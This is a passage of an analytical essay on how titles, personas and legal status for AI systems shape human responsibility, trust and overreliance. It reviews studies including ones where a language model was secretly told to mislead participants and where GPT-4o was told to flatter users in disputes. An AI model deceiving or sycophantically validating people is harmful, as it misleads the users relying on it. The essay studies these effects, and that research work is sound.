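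The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, whereas the main result from Wiles and colleagues compares an AI employee with an AI tool. Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, Alex. In firms without AI on the chart, managers took about 4 points more responsibility when ALEX-3 had drafted the documents than when Alex had. This is the direction Nyilasy and colleagues would expect, though the difference was not significant. In firms with AI on the chart, managers took about 6 points less responsibility with ALEX-3 than with Alex.

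Perhaps people normally assume that humans control an AI system, and an official post weakens that assumption. The bank stories gave the AI a task but no rank or reporting line, so an experimenter could test this explanation by adding a job title and a place on the organization chart to the same stories. Both sets of results also come from invented situations in which nobody could lose a job, and a manager facing a real disciplinary hearing might blame the software whatever its title.

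### What colleagues make of an AI teammate

Employees do not always accept the position that an employer gives an AI system. Google researchers placed an agent in the group chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It had its own account and a friendly persona, and the teams could give it the same access as a human colleague. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 of its users for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* and found that they disagreed about what it was.

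One team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member said it had a "soul". A participant on another team rejected the idea of an AI teammate and compared the agent to ordinary coding software. Others gave it a lower rank than the company had intended, calling it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". These descriptions liken the agent to a person, but they also give people a reason to check its work. Presenting a machine as a junior colleague could therefore make people more careful, at least if they have seen it fail.

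This agent failed repeatedly. It cited out-of-date notes as if they were settled policy, and it tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. It also affected people in ways unrelated to its accuracy. When an engineering lead publicly told it to stop talking, it sent a private message asking for such criticism to be made offline. The lead was impressed and shared the message, and a colleague concluded that the agent "has a feeling".

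We can't tell from the interviews how common any of these reactions were, because Qadri and colleagues chose people for their different opinions. Most were software engineers, who know more than most office workers about how such systems fail. They had also agreed to have the agent on their teams, whereas employees rarely have a say in who appears on the organisational chart.

*To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three technology companies. They found it easy to say who was responsible for the result when they thought of a language model as a tool, but were less sure when they thought of it as a teammate. Some then delayed or abandoned systems that worked well technically. The exception was brainstorming, where they welcomed a collaborator because nobody would act on the ideas without further thought.

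Blurred responsibility made the managers in Wiles and colleagues' study less careful, but it made these designers more cautious. Timing may explain the difference. The designers were still deciding whether to introduce a system and expected to answer for the outcome, while the managers had a document in front of them and a system already in place.

Some management writers recommend the employee comparison. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises leaders to treat agents more like employees, with defined roles, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. Fuller means that the employer should supervise the agent as it would a new recruit. This is compatible with the advice of Kropp and colleagues, who are worried about firms that adopt the name and the job title without the supervision. The survey suggests that managers are divided. In the tool group, 58% said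 they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 35% were comfortable seeing one on the chart.

### Albania's AI minister

Governments can give AI systems grander titles than employers can. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. He said Diella would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". The plan was to move responsibility for tenders to Diella gradually, so it received the title before most of the work.

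Diella began in January 2025 as a text chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it directed people to the service they needed. The government's information agency built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. A later version had a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress, both based on the actress Anila Bisha. By mid-2025 it had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents. The website's existing software produced those documents, so Diella's name and appearance did not affect them.

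On 18 September 2025 Rama showed parliament a video in which the animated minister, Diella, said it had come to help people, not to replace them. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new government's programme. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's group in parliament, called Diella "a virtual façade" that hid the government's thefts. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, by which he meant AI assistants for members of parliament.

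Bardhi's charge resembles Keane's worry that people who grant an AI too much power will forget the company behind it. A minister who cannot take a bribe draws attention away from the people who write the tender rules, choose the data and can overrule the result. But the appointment also attracted journalists and critics to a procurement system that few people outside Albania had thought about, so the title may have increased scrutiny of the government, at least for a while.

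Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the presidential decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 (Albanian Daily News, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment*, 2026). The judges said that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability. They also found that the challenged provisions had no independent constitutional effect that they could review, that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring the case, and that the case did not concern any specific constitutional office-holder.

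The court therefore left the title in place largely because the judges thought it had changed nothing in constitutional law. The government had announced a status without conferring the powers that normally go with it. Someone who read only that the court had refused to overturn the appointment might think the judges had approved an AI minister.

No published survey seems to have measured whether the title made Albanians trust Diella's answers more. Any effect would be hard to separate from that of the website, since a chatbot on an official portal already has the government's endorsement. People who think their government is honest may transfer that confidence to the system, while those who agree with Bardhi may trust it less than they did before the appointment. A useful survey would therefore ask people what they think of both the government and Diella, and check whether they had acted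 on any incorrect directions.

A forerunner of Diella was Sophia, a humanoid robot made by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia a citizen. The government did not explain what rights or duties this involved. Critics noted that Sophia had appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, when Saudi women needed a guardian's permission to travel abroad. Like Diella's title, the citizenship drew attention to the government that granted it and made no known difference to what the machine could do.

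### Developers who describe their models as characters

Developers are unusual endorsers because they make the thing they endorse and know more about it than anyone else. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic published a long document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. The company uses the document in training, so it affects how the models behave as well as what the public thinks of them.

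Anthropic gives practical reasons for training a character instead of relying mainly on rules. Rules cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn the wrong lesson from them. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user mentions feelings, even when this does not help the user, might learn a general habit of protecting itself at the user's expense. Anthropic also worries that a model trained only to obey would have no other values to fall back on if the obedience failed.

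These engineering claims could be correct even if Claude has no inner life, and even if the company never mentioned a character to its users. Presenting Claude to the public as having a character is a separate choice, although a company that trains a model this way has good reason to say so openly. The constitution also discusses whether Claude might have interests that matter morally, which the engineering does not require. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about this, and it apologises to its models for any harm it may already have done them.

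Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, takes the opposite view in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argues that AI systems will soon seem conscious whether or not they are, and that many people will then campaign for their rights. He wants developers to avoid claiming that their systems are conscious and to design them not to seem conscious. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and sells its own assistant as a "companion", so neither company is a neutral judge of how human a chatbot should seem.

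When a developer says it is unsure whether its chatbot can suffer, people may still conclude that the chatbot has a mind. Manufacturers don't normally raise this question about their products, so raising it suggests that the possibility is worth taking seriously. But if the uncertainty is real, staying silent or denying the possibility would also mislead people. Anthropic cannot describe its position honestly without some risk that users will take it as a stronger claim than it is.

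A statement about a model's values probably matters more for reliance than a statement about its moral status. Someone who reads that Claude's developer has trained it to be honest has a reason to believe its figures, though the strength of that reason depends on how good the training was, and even an honest source can be wrong. Thinking that Claude might suffer is a reason to be polite to it, but not to believe its figures.

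Researchers have not yet tested how people respond when a developer makes statements about its own model's character. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose video presenting language models as companions changed viewers' beliefs about the models but did not noticeably change their reliance on one. Those viewers had no reason to distrust the researchers who showed them the video. People might give a developer's statement more weight because the company has inside knowledge, or less because it has something to sell. Researchers could find out by showing people the same paragraph about a model's character and attributing it to the developer, a university or nobody.

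### Personhood as a status that people confer

These cases reflect a disagreement about what a person is. On one account, personhood is a status that communities grant for their own purposes, much as they grant citizenship. The law already gives it to things without minds. A company, for example, can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, and two human guardians speak for it.

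Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply this account to AI in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately. An AI agent that trades online might need to hold money and be open to legal claims, but not to vote. A customer cheated by the agent could then recover the loss from its funds, even if nobody could trace the agent's owner. This would not require settling whether the agent was conscious. Leibo and colleagues also recognise that designers can exploit people's social instincts by making a machine seem like a person when doing so serves no such practical purpose.

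On 30 October 2026, according to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He added that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. O'Donnell mentions a case in which human responsibility was obscured. After a bomb hit a girls' school in Iran, many people blamed Claude, although the evidence pointed to a series of human errors.

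The two positions are partly compatible, because one concerns what legal personhood is and the other what it would do. Leibo and colleagues want to confer responsibilities so that someone is answerable, while the Pope fears that giving a machine responsibilities will help the people behind it avoid their own. Company law partly supports both sides. Creditors can sue a company because it is a legal person, but that status also usually protects the shareholders' own money when the company cannot pay.

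They differ more deeply about moral personhood. In Catholic teaching, human dignity does not depend on anyone's recognition, so a community cannot give it to a machine or take it away from a human being. This answers the serious objection that, under the conferral account, a community able to grant personhood could also withhold it from people it disliked. A supporter of conferral can avoid the objection by limiting the account to legal status, but then it no longer explains why anyone should mind if a chatbot suffers.

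The workplace evidence gives the Pope's concern limited support. The shift of responsibility to ALEX-3 is uncertain, and the bank stories shifted responsibility towards the human. None of these machines had legal personhood or its own money. ALEX-3 received some of the blame but could not have paid for a mistake, whereas Leibo and colleagues' trading agent would have funds that a court could seize.

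## When people follow a machine: deference and overtrust

People may follow a machine because it seems competent, well-meaning or in charge. Suppose a robot in a hospital lobby sends a visitor to the third floor. She might think it knows the building, is there to help her, or acts on the hospital's authority. She would take the lift in each case, so an observer couldn't tell her reason from her behaviour.

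When something goes wrong, a visitor's response depends on why she follows the robot. If she relies on its competence, she should ignore it after it has sent her to the wrong ward. If she relies on its goodwill, she may forgive that mistake but stop trusting the robot when she learns that the hospital programmed it to lead visitors past the gift shop. If she thinks it is in charge, she may go where it points even if she suspects that it is wrong. She is then obeying the robot without deferring to it, because she keeps her own opinion but acts against it.

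The argument that social framing causes overreliance is that it makes people see a machine as an agent, which leads them to trust it and then to act on that trust. Competence and goodwill fit this argument because both are reasons to trust, but people may obey a machine without trusting it.

### Following a guide robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a mock fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down.

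The volunteers then read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was lit up in red and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, which was marked with exit signs.

The institute reports that there were 42 volunteers, most of them students, and that all of them followed the robot however badly it had performed before. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, put the number who followed it at 26. The other volunteers probably took part in versions where the robot also made obvious errors during the fire. In those versions people questioned the robot, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

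The researchers suggest that people followed the robot because it became an "authority figure" under time pressure. Faith in its competence does not explain this well, because its earlier mistakes made no visible difference. Booth and colleagues add that several participants said the sign, which lit up during the evacuation, made the robot seem more legitimate. The words on the robot's side may therefore have worked like a job title. But no participant saw the same robot without the sign, and people explaining a hurried decision may mention whatever they remember seeing.

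Following the robot was also fairly sensible. Smoke filled the hallway the volunteers had come through, so they had a good reason to try another exit. They knew they were taking part in university research, and probably assumed the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. They may have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers rather than the robot itself.

Another possible explanation is the emergency itself. Wagner, one of the researchers on the smoke experiment, writes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in emergencies tend to be tense, confused and pliable, and to react to a robot without considering its performance. If so, a flashing arrow might have worked as well as a robot with a title. Even in evacuations, people do not always follow robots. Wagner also cites a simulated evacuation in which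 a robot persuaded only about 12% of people to follow it.

### Orders from a small robot

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) tested obedience more directly in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* They adapted Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Their participants instead had to rename computer files for up to 80 minutes. If participants tried to stop, the experimenter replied up to four times, more firmly each time, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

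Half of the participants had a human experimenter, played by a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. A hidden person controlled the robot. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), an article by two of the researchers, reports that 86% obeyed the man to the end and 46% obeyed the robot.

The participants had heard twice, and read once, that they could leave at any time. Many raised this with the robot, argued with it or proposed compromises, and then continued. Some said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken. Those participants can hardly have stayed because they trusted its judgement, so people can comply with a machine without trusting it.

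The participants may not have been obeying the robot either. The researchers had told them they were helping the engineering department test it, so those who stayed may have been doing the engineers a favour. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may deflect the authority role "from the robot to a person". This resembles Bloch's point about treating an object as a relay between persons. To find out what the robot added, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same four replies as text on a screen.

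Later studies found different gaps between robots and humans:

- **A larger robot.** At SWPS University in Poland, Konrad Maj and colleagues repeated the file task with a humanoid robot called Pepper. SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss* reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. People renamed an average of 224 files for the robot and 355 for the human, so those who obeyed the robot may have done so half-heartedly.
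- **Electric shocks.** Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used a milder form of Milgram's procedure and found very high obedience to both a robot and a professor. Each had only 20 participants. If 90% obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot would have had to fall to about 50% for a study of this size to have a good chance of detecting the difference.
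- **Different machines.** Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, found that about half of people kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body made no detectable difference, and neither did whether it seemed autonomous. They suggest that its perceived authority may matter more.

*Whose Job Is It Anyway*, an early experiment on robot co-workers, varied the rank of the same robot, which none of these three comparisons did. People did a sorting and assembly task with a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, and the experiment tested each kind of partner as a subordinate, a peer and a supervisor. People kept more responsibility for the work when the robot was machine-like and subordinate. This fits the idea that an official position can change who feels responsible, as Wiles and colleagues suspect happened with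 ALEX-3.

But a higher rank does not always make a robot more persuasive. In an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat (2021), a Nao robot tried to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. It was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority that controlled their rewards and penalties. People may resent a machine that can punish them, and obeying an order to keep working is different from accepting that one's answer was wrong. If an employer makes an AI system a manager, employees could therefore follow its instructions more but agree with its opinions less.

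### Cookies at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues tested whether people would be more likely to let a robot into a locked building if it appeared to be making a delivery. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned residents not to let strangers follow them inside, and students had recently received an email about thieves who got in that way. Sometimes the robot had no disguise, and at other times it carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and added, "I am making a delivery."

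| Who met the robot | Let in the plain robot | Let in the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | 3 of 16 (19%) | 16 of 21 (76%) |
| Groups | 10 of 14 (71%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise made a large difference to people who were alone. It gave the robot a reason to be there, though it did not put the robot in charge of anyone or show that it was good at its job. People who met the plain version often said they could not work out its purpose. The delivery company's logo seems to have given the robot some authority, at least for the claim that it belonged inside.

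The logo, the cookies and the spoken explanation all changed together, so any of them could have caused the effect. People may also have opened the door so that a hungry neighbour would get the order. People let human strangers in too. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and people still helped it in 13 of those 15. The interviewers may have contributed to this pattern by asking people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations". Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed someone else, such as the dormitory's security staff, would deal with the danger.

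The study defines overtrust as a belief that the robot will not deceive people or put them at risk, but it counts every successful entry as overtrust. Someone who holds the door for a robot they think could be a bomb has acted dangerously, but does not seem to hold that belief. Politeness, curiosity or a weak sense of responsibility would explain the behaviour more easily.

Participants who reported more trust in autonomous systems in general were more likely to open the door (a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 15% of the variation). Whether they thought the robot was acting autonomously made no detectable difference, just as Geiskkovitch and colleagues found for obedience. Neither study came closer than this to measuring whether people saw the robot as an agent, so neither supports the idea that people follow robots because they see them as agents.

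### Clever, kind or conscious

Research on language models can distinguish more precisely between people's beliefs about the machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people how far they thought a language model had consciousness, intelligence and other mental capacities. Participants then made decisions they could revise after seeing a model's advice.

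People took more of the model's advice if they thought it was more intelligent, but not if they thought it was more conscious. Those who attributed more experience to it, such as emotions, tended to take less. This makes sense if they wanted a good answer, because an adviser's feelings do not make its answers more accurate and might cloud its judgement. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that ratings of cognitive capacities predicted agreement with Theta, but ratings of "emotional" capacities did not.

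Colombatto and colleagues measured these beliefs without changing them, so the result does not show that convincing someone a chatbot is intelligent would make them follow its advice. People who already like AI may rate it as more intelligent and also take more of its advice. The lack of a positive link between believing a chatbot is conscious and taking its advice is still informative, because a general liking for AI would tend to create that link too.

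Trust ratings divide in a similar way. The Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence and found that human-likeness was linked to ratings of benevolence (standardised coefficient 0.34) but barely to ratings of ability (0.02). Perceived intelligence was most strongly linked to ability (0.65).

Accounting for intelligence matters here. People who thought the assistant was cleverer also thought it was more human (0.39), so the model implies that human-likeness and ability were themselves correlated at about 0.27:

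0.39 × 0.65 + 0.02 ≈ 0.27.

Perceived intelligence accounts for nearly all of this. A persona could raise perceived ability indirectly if seeing a chatbot as human makes people think it is clever, but it would add nothing if being clever merely makes a chatbot seem more human. Mao and colleagues measured everything in one survey, so they cannot tell which is right. The six-country experiment supports the second possibility, because its personas made the chatbot seem more human but not more intelligent.

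This may also explain an apparent conflict with *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. In that experiment, 1,256 people used a financial advice system that came in several human-like designs. Those who saw it as more human reported more emotional trust and more trust in its competence, and on average saw less risk in following it. The main analysis compared people by how human the system seemed to them, not by which design they saw, so their existing views of AI could account for part of the result.

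Among people who knew little about finance, those who saw the system as more human trusted its competence more and so perceived less risk. Among people who knew more about finance, those who saw it as more human perceived more risk. A persona may therefore reassure the people least able to check the advice and put off those who could catch its mistakes.

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* also summarises *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), in which 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model with or without speech. People who saw the model as more human rated its information as more accurate and the consequences of misinformation as less risky. Believing that information is accurate is closer to relying on it than liking a chatbot is, but a rating doesn't show whether people would act on the information.

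Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also link anthropomorphism to trust. Mao and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 65 articles, which found that a system's performance and its anthropomorphism were both associated with trust in AI. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* cites another, from research on robots, which found that anthropomorphism had a robust positive effect on trust.

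Combining studies gives a more precise average but doesn't correct the weaknesses of the rating scales most of them use. Many such studies could firmly establish that people find human-like machines friendly without establishing that people accept more of those machines' mistakes. Robots also have bodies, faces and movements, so an average from robot studies may not apply to a chatbot with a name at the top of a text window.

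### An adviser that is always wrong

In November 2026 Jones and colleagues reported how people respond when a language model keeps giving them bad advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. In some conditions, that answer was wrong for all of the first four questions. The researchers recorded whether the model changed the participant's mind on the fifth.

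In the third experiment, the fifth question was one the participant had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The model always recommended the wrong answer. Some of the 420 participants talked with it, while others saw only its recommendation, with no reasons. The table shows the share who abandoned their correct answer.

| What participants saw | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
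|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers never revealed | 38% | 48% |
| Recommendation only, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| Recommendation only, correct answers never revealed | 19% | 16% |

When people learned the correct answers, they relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. Without that information, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. This suggests that people are willing to judge a language model's competence, but that talking to it gives them little evidence to use. Most everyday use resembles the version without feedback, because someone who asks a chatbot about a diet or a career may wait years to find out whether the answer was right.

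Comparing the conversations with the bare recommendations helps separate deference from persuasion. Someone who sees only a recommendation has no reason to follow it except its source, so changing a confident answer is close to pure deference. Overall, 17% did so, compared with 42% after a conversation. The model's arguments seem to have mattered more than its standing, at least when people began with a firm opinion. A title would add to the model's standing without changing its arguments.

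The first experiment also tested whether people could distinguish incompetence from ill will. On seven-point scales, participants misled four times rated the chance that the adviser had made errors at 5.7 and the chance that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They knew it was unreliable but could not tell why, although the cause in that experiment was always deception. If a persona mainly makes a chatbot seem kinder, as Mao's results suggest, it would influence people's judgement of the chatbot's intentions, which they find harder to correct from experience than their judgement of its reliability.

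A finding about flattery gives some evidence that goodwill affects reliance. Conversations that the model opened with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of ending in agreement. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade.

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right either four times out of four or two. The better record raised GPT-5's success rate from 55% to 90%, but the human advisers' rate only from 45% to 51%. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. People may expect a machine to perform more consistently than a person, or GPT-5 may have explained its correct answers better.

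These experiments show that people relied too much on the adviser, but not that social framing causes overreliance. The adviser had no name, title or office, and participants had read that it might not always be correct. Unlike an ordinary assistant, it was also instructed to persuade people of falsehoods.

### Why the measures disagree

Different measures of trust could give different results and all be accurate, because each records something different. If an employer gives its AI assistant a friendly persona and a place on the organisational chart, staff might rate it as more trustworthy because some of the survey questions are about whether it has their interests at heart. In a trust game, the same staff might still give it no more money than before. They might also miss more of its errors because they feel less responsible for its work.

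Schimmelpfennig's trust game concerned whether a chatbot would share points, Chen's task concerned whether its answers were right, and Wiles's concerned whether managers found mistakes in a document. A change in perceived goodwill should matter most in a game, a change in perceived competence in a question-and-answer task, and a change in responsibility when people check a document. If researchers call all of these "trust", their findings will contradict each other partly because they use one word for different things.

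People also don't fully know how well they are paying attention. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes an experiment in which people looked for defects either alone or with a robot partner. Those with a robot made a similar effort and believed they had taken responsibility for the task, but they performed much worse. The researchers suggest that these participants looked at the information without consciously processing it. A questionnaire would not have revealed this. The comparison group worked alone, though, so a human partner might have had the same effect.

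In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the discrepancy was reversed. Participants never learned the correct answers, but they still thought the always-wrong adviser was incorrect more often than the always-right one (ratings of 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet on the last question, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 89% of participants and the always-right one persuaded 90%. Participants were initially unsure of their answer to that question, so they may have seen no better option than to follow the adviser.

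Behavioural measures also have a statistical weakness, because when framing changes behaviour by changing trust, its effect on behaviour is smaller than its effect on trust. Suppose trust correlates at 0.5 with the amount passed in a trust game. If framing raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations and affects nothing else, it will raise the amount passed by only 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.2 with 80% probability takes about 390 people in each group, whereas detecting 0.1 takes about 1,570. A study can therefore detect a rise in trust ratings but miss a real change in behaviour.

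### What becomes of the argument

The evidence contradicts the argument's second premise, that attributing more agency to a machine generally raises trust in it. Chen's companion video and Schimmelpfennig's personas made AI seem more like a person but did not detectably raise trust overall. Attributing consciousness to a language model was not associated with taking more of its advice. The strongest evidence for the premise is Waytz's self-driving car, Iris, but people's own ratings of their trust in it did not rise significantly.

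People who see an assistant as more human tend to think it has better intentions, though no experiment has shown that one causes the other. Researchers have seldom isolated agency, strictly defined as acting on one's own intentions. Mao, for example, asked people whether the assistant "feels like a person", and someone could say yes because of its tone.

The third premise, that more trust produces more reliance, has moderate support. Students with more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to open the door, and when people received feedback, their ratings of an adviser broadly matched how often they followed it. Both groups gave their ratings after acting, so they may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. Reliance also doesn't always match trust. People renamed files for a robot they thought was broken, and Maier's participants trusted the AI's advice on charity much more than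 a stranger's but did not give more money. Raising trust may increase reliance, but preventing that increase would not remove reliance that comes from obedience, haste or a weak sense of responsibility.

The fourth premise is that the added reliance is more than the machine's accuracy warrants. No one has tested this for names, titles or ceremonies. The nearest evidence is that people caught fewer errors in firms with AI on the organisational chart, but a change in responsibility explains this better than a change in trust does.

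A test would need to record who is right when the person and the machine disagree. On a question with two options, exactly one of them is. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, and suppose that a title makes people switch to its answer in an extra share *d* of disagreements, whether or not it is right. The share of disagreements that end with the right answer then changes by

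*dq* − *d*(1 − *q*) = *d*(2*q* − 1).

If the machine is right in 80% of disagreements and the title adds 10 switches per 100, people gain 8 right answers and lose 2. If it is right in only 30%, they gain 3 and lose 7. Jones and colleagues designed their first experiment so that the model was right in about half of disagreements on the last question. The model changed people's minds 79% of the time, but their accuracy fell only slightly, from 51% to 47%.

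The same title could therefore help a novice and harm an expert using the same system. When a novice disagrees with the machine, the novice is usually wrong, so switching to its answer more often helps. An expert makes fewer easy mistakes, so a larger share of the expert's disagreements with the machine come from the machine's errors. Even a novice who gets more answers right can end up worse off if the few wrong ones do serious harm, as when a chatbot gives nine good recipes and one dangerous dose.

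## Ways to keep trust in proportion

Someone whose chatbot gives nine good recipes and recommends one dangerous dose of medicine needs to reject the dose and keep the recipes. Lowering trust in all ten answers will not achieve this. If the chatbot is right in most of its disagreements with people, those who trust it less will lose more right answers than they gain.

A remedy can change what people read about the system, how the system writes, what users must do with its output, or what the law allows. Whether a remedy helps depends on why people were relying on the system.

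### Warnings and labels

A label is the easiest remedy to apply. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three labels against *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real dispute from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight messages. The model had hidden instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

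One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The first version read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong, and the third added that this harms relationships and well-being. The table shows how each group differed from the group without a label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

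| Outcome | Plain AI label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | under 0.08* | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08* | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08* | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05* | −0.08* | −0.09* |
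| Willingness to make amends | +0.03* | +0.06* | −0.01* |

The plain label had no measurable effect, probably because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. The flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but barely changed what they thought about their own dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

The gap between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, and these figures are too close to count only the first as an effect. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered, but the margins of error for that belief extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so they don't rule out an effect that large. If the warnings worked by lowering trust by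 0.18, an effect on influence of about half that size would not be surprising. The evidence that the warnings didn't work is stronger for willingness to make amends, on which the longer warning had almost exactly zero effect.

Flattery may also influence people in a way that warnings do not affect. None of the labels changed how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may accept that a general warning applies to other users but doubt that it applies to themselves.

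Warnings on false news stories have done better, reducing both belief in the stories and sharing. Each warning applies to a particular claim, whereas a banner covers everything a chatbot writes. A label beside the dangerous dose would not cast doubt on the recipes, but a person or other software has to know that the dose is wrong. General education has the same limitation. The video that explained next-word prediction made people warier of self-contradictory answers, but they could not tell which of those answers were right.

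### Making the output sound less human

A developer can delete a chatbot's name in a minute, but a human-like manner runs through all of its wording. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure this manner by estimating whether a reply sounds more like something a person would say or something a thing would produce. They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of the reply and use GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how probable each combination is:

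score = log [*P*("He said" or "She said" + reply) / *P*("It said" + reply)].

"Hello!" scores above zero and a string of computer code scores below it. The scores broadly matched the judgements of four human annotators.

In five large collections of people's choices between two chatbot replies, the preferred reply was on average slightly less human-like. The largest gap was only about 4%, and the replies differed in more than tone. In one pair, the rejected chatbot claimed to be 30 years old, and people may have disliked the falsehood more than the style.

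Cheng and colleagues then retrained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the less human-like one. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair. The new model sounded less human and did better on tests of reasoning, safety and difficult conversations. It did worse on ordinary chat, where openings such as "Sure, I can help with that!" score higher. Some of the improvement in reasoning may be an artefact of the test, because in one part the word "I" appeared in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

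When people compared the two models on 500 prompts, they preferred the new one for 40% and the original for 36%, which is not a significant difference. People who chose the original called it "friendly" and "engaging", while those who chose the new one found it less wordy. Some of them also disliked an AI pretending to be sorry. The researchers did not test whether the new model led people to accept fewer wrong answers.

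Making a chatbot's manner less human-like may do little to lower trust, since adding a human-like manner did not detectably raise it in the six-country experiment. A plainer manner seems more likely to weaken the impression that a chatbot means well, or to slow the growth of attachment. It would do nothing about ALEX-3's place on the organisational chart, because a budget is mostly figures and has little manner to change.

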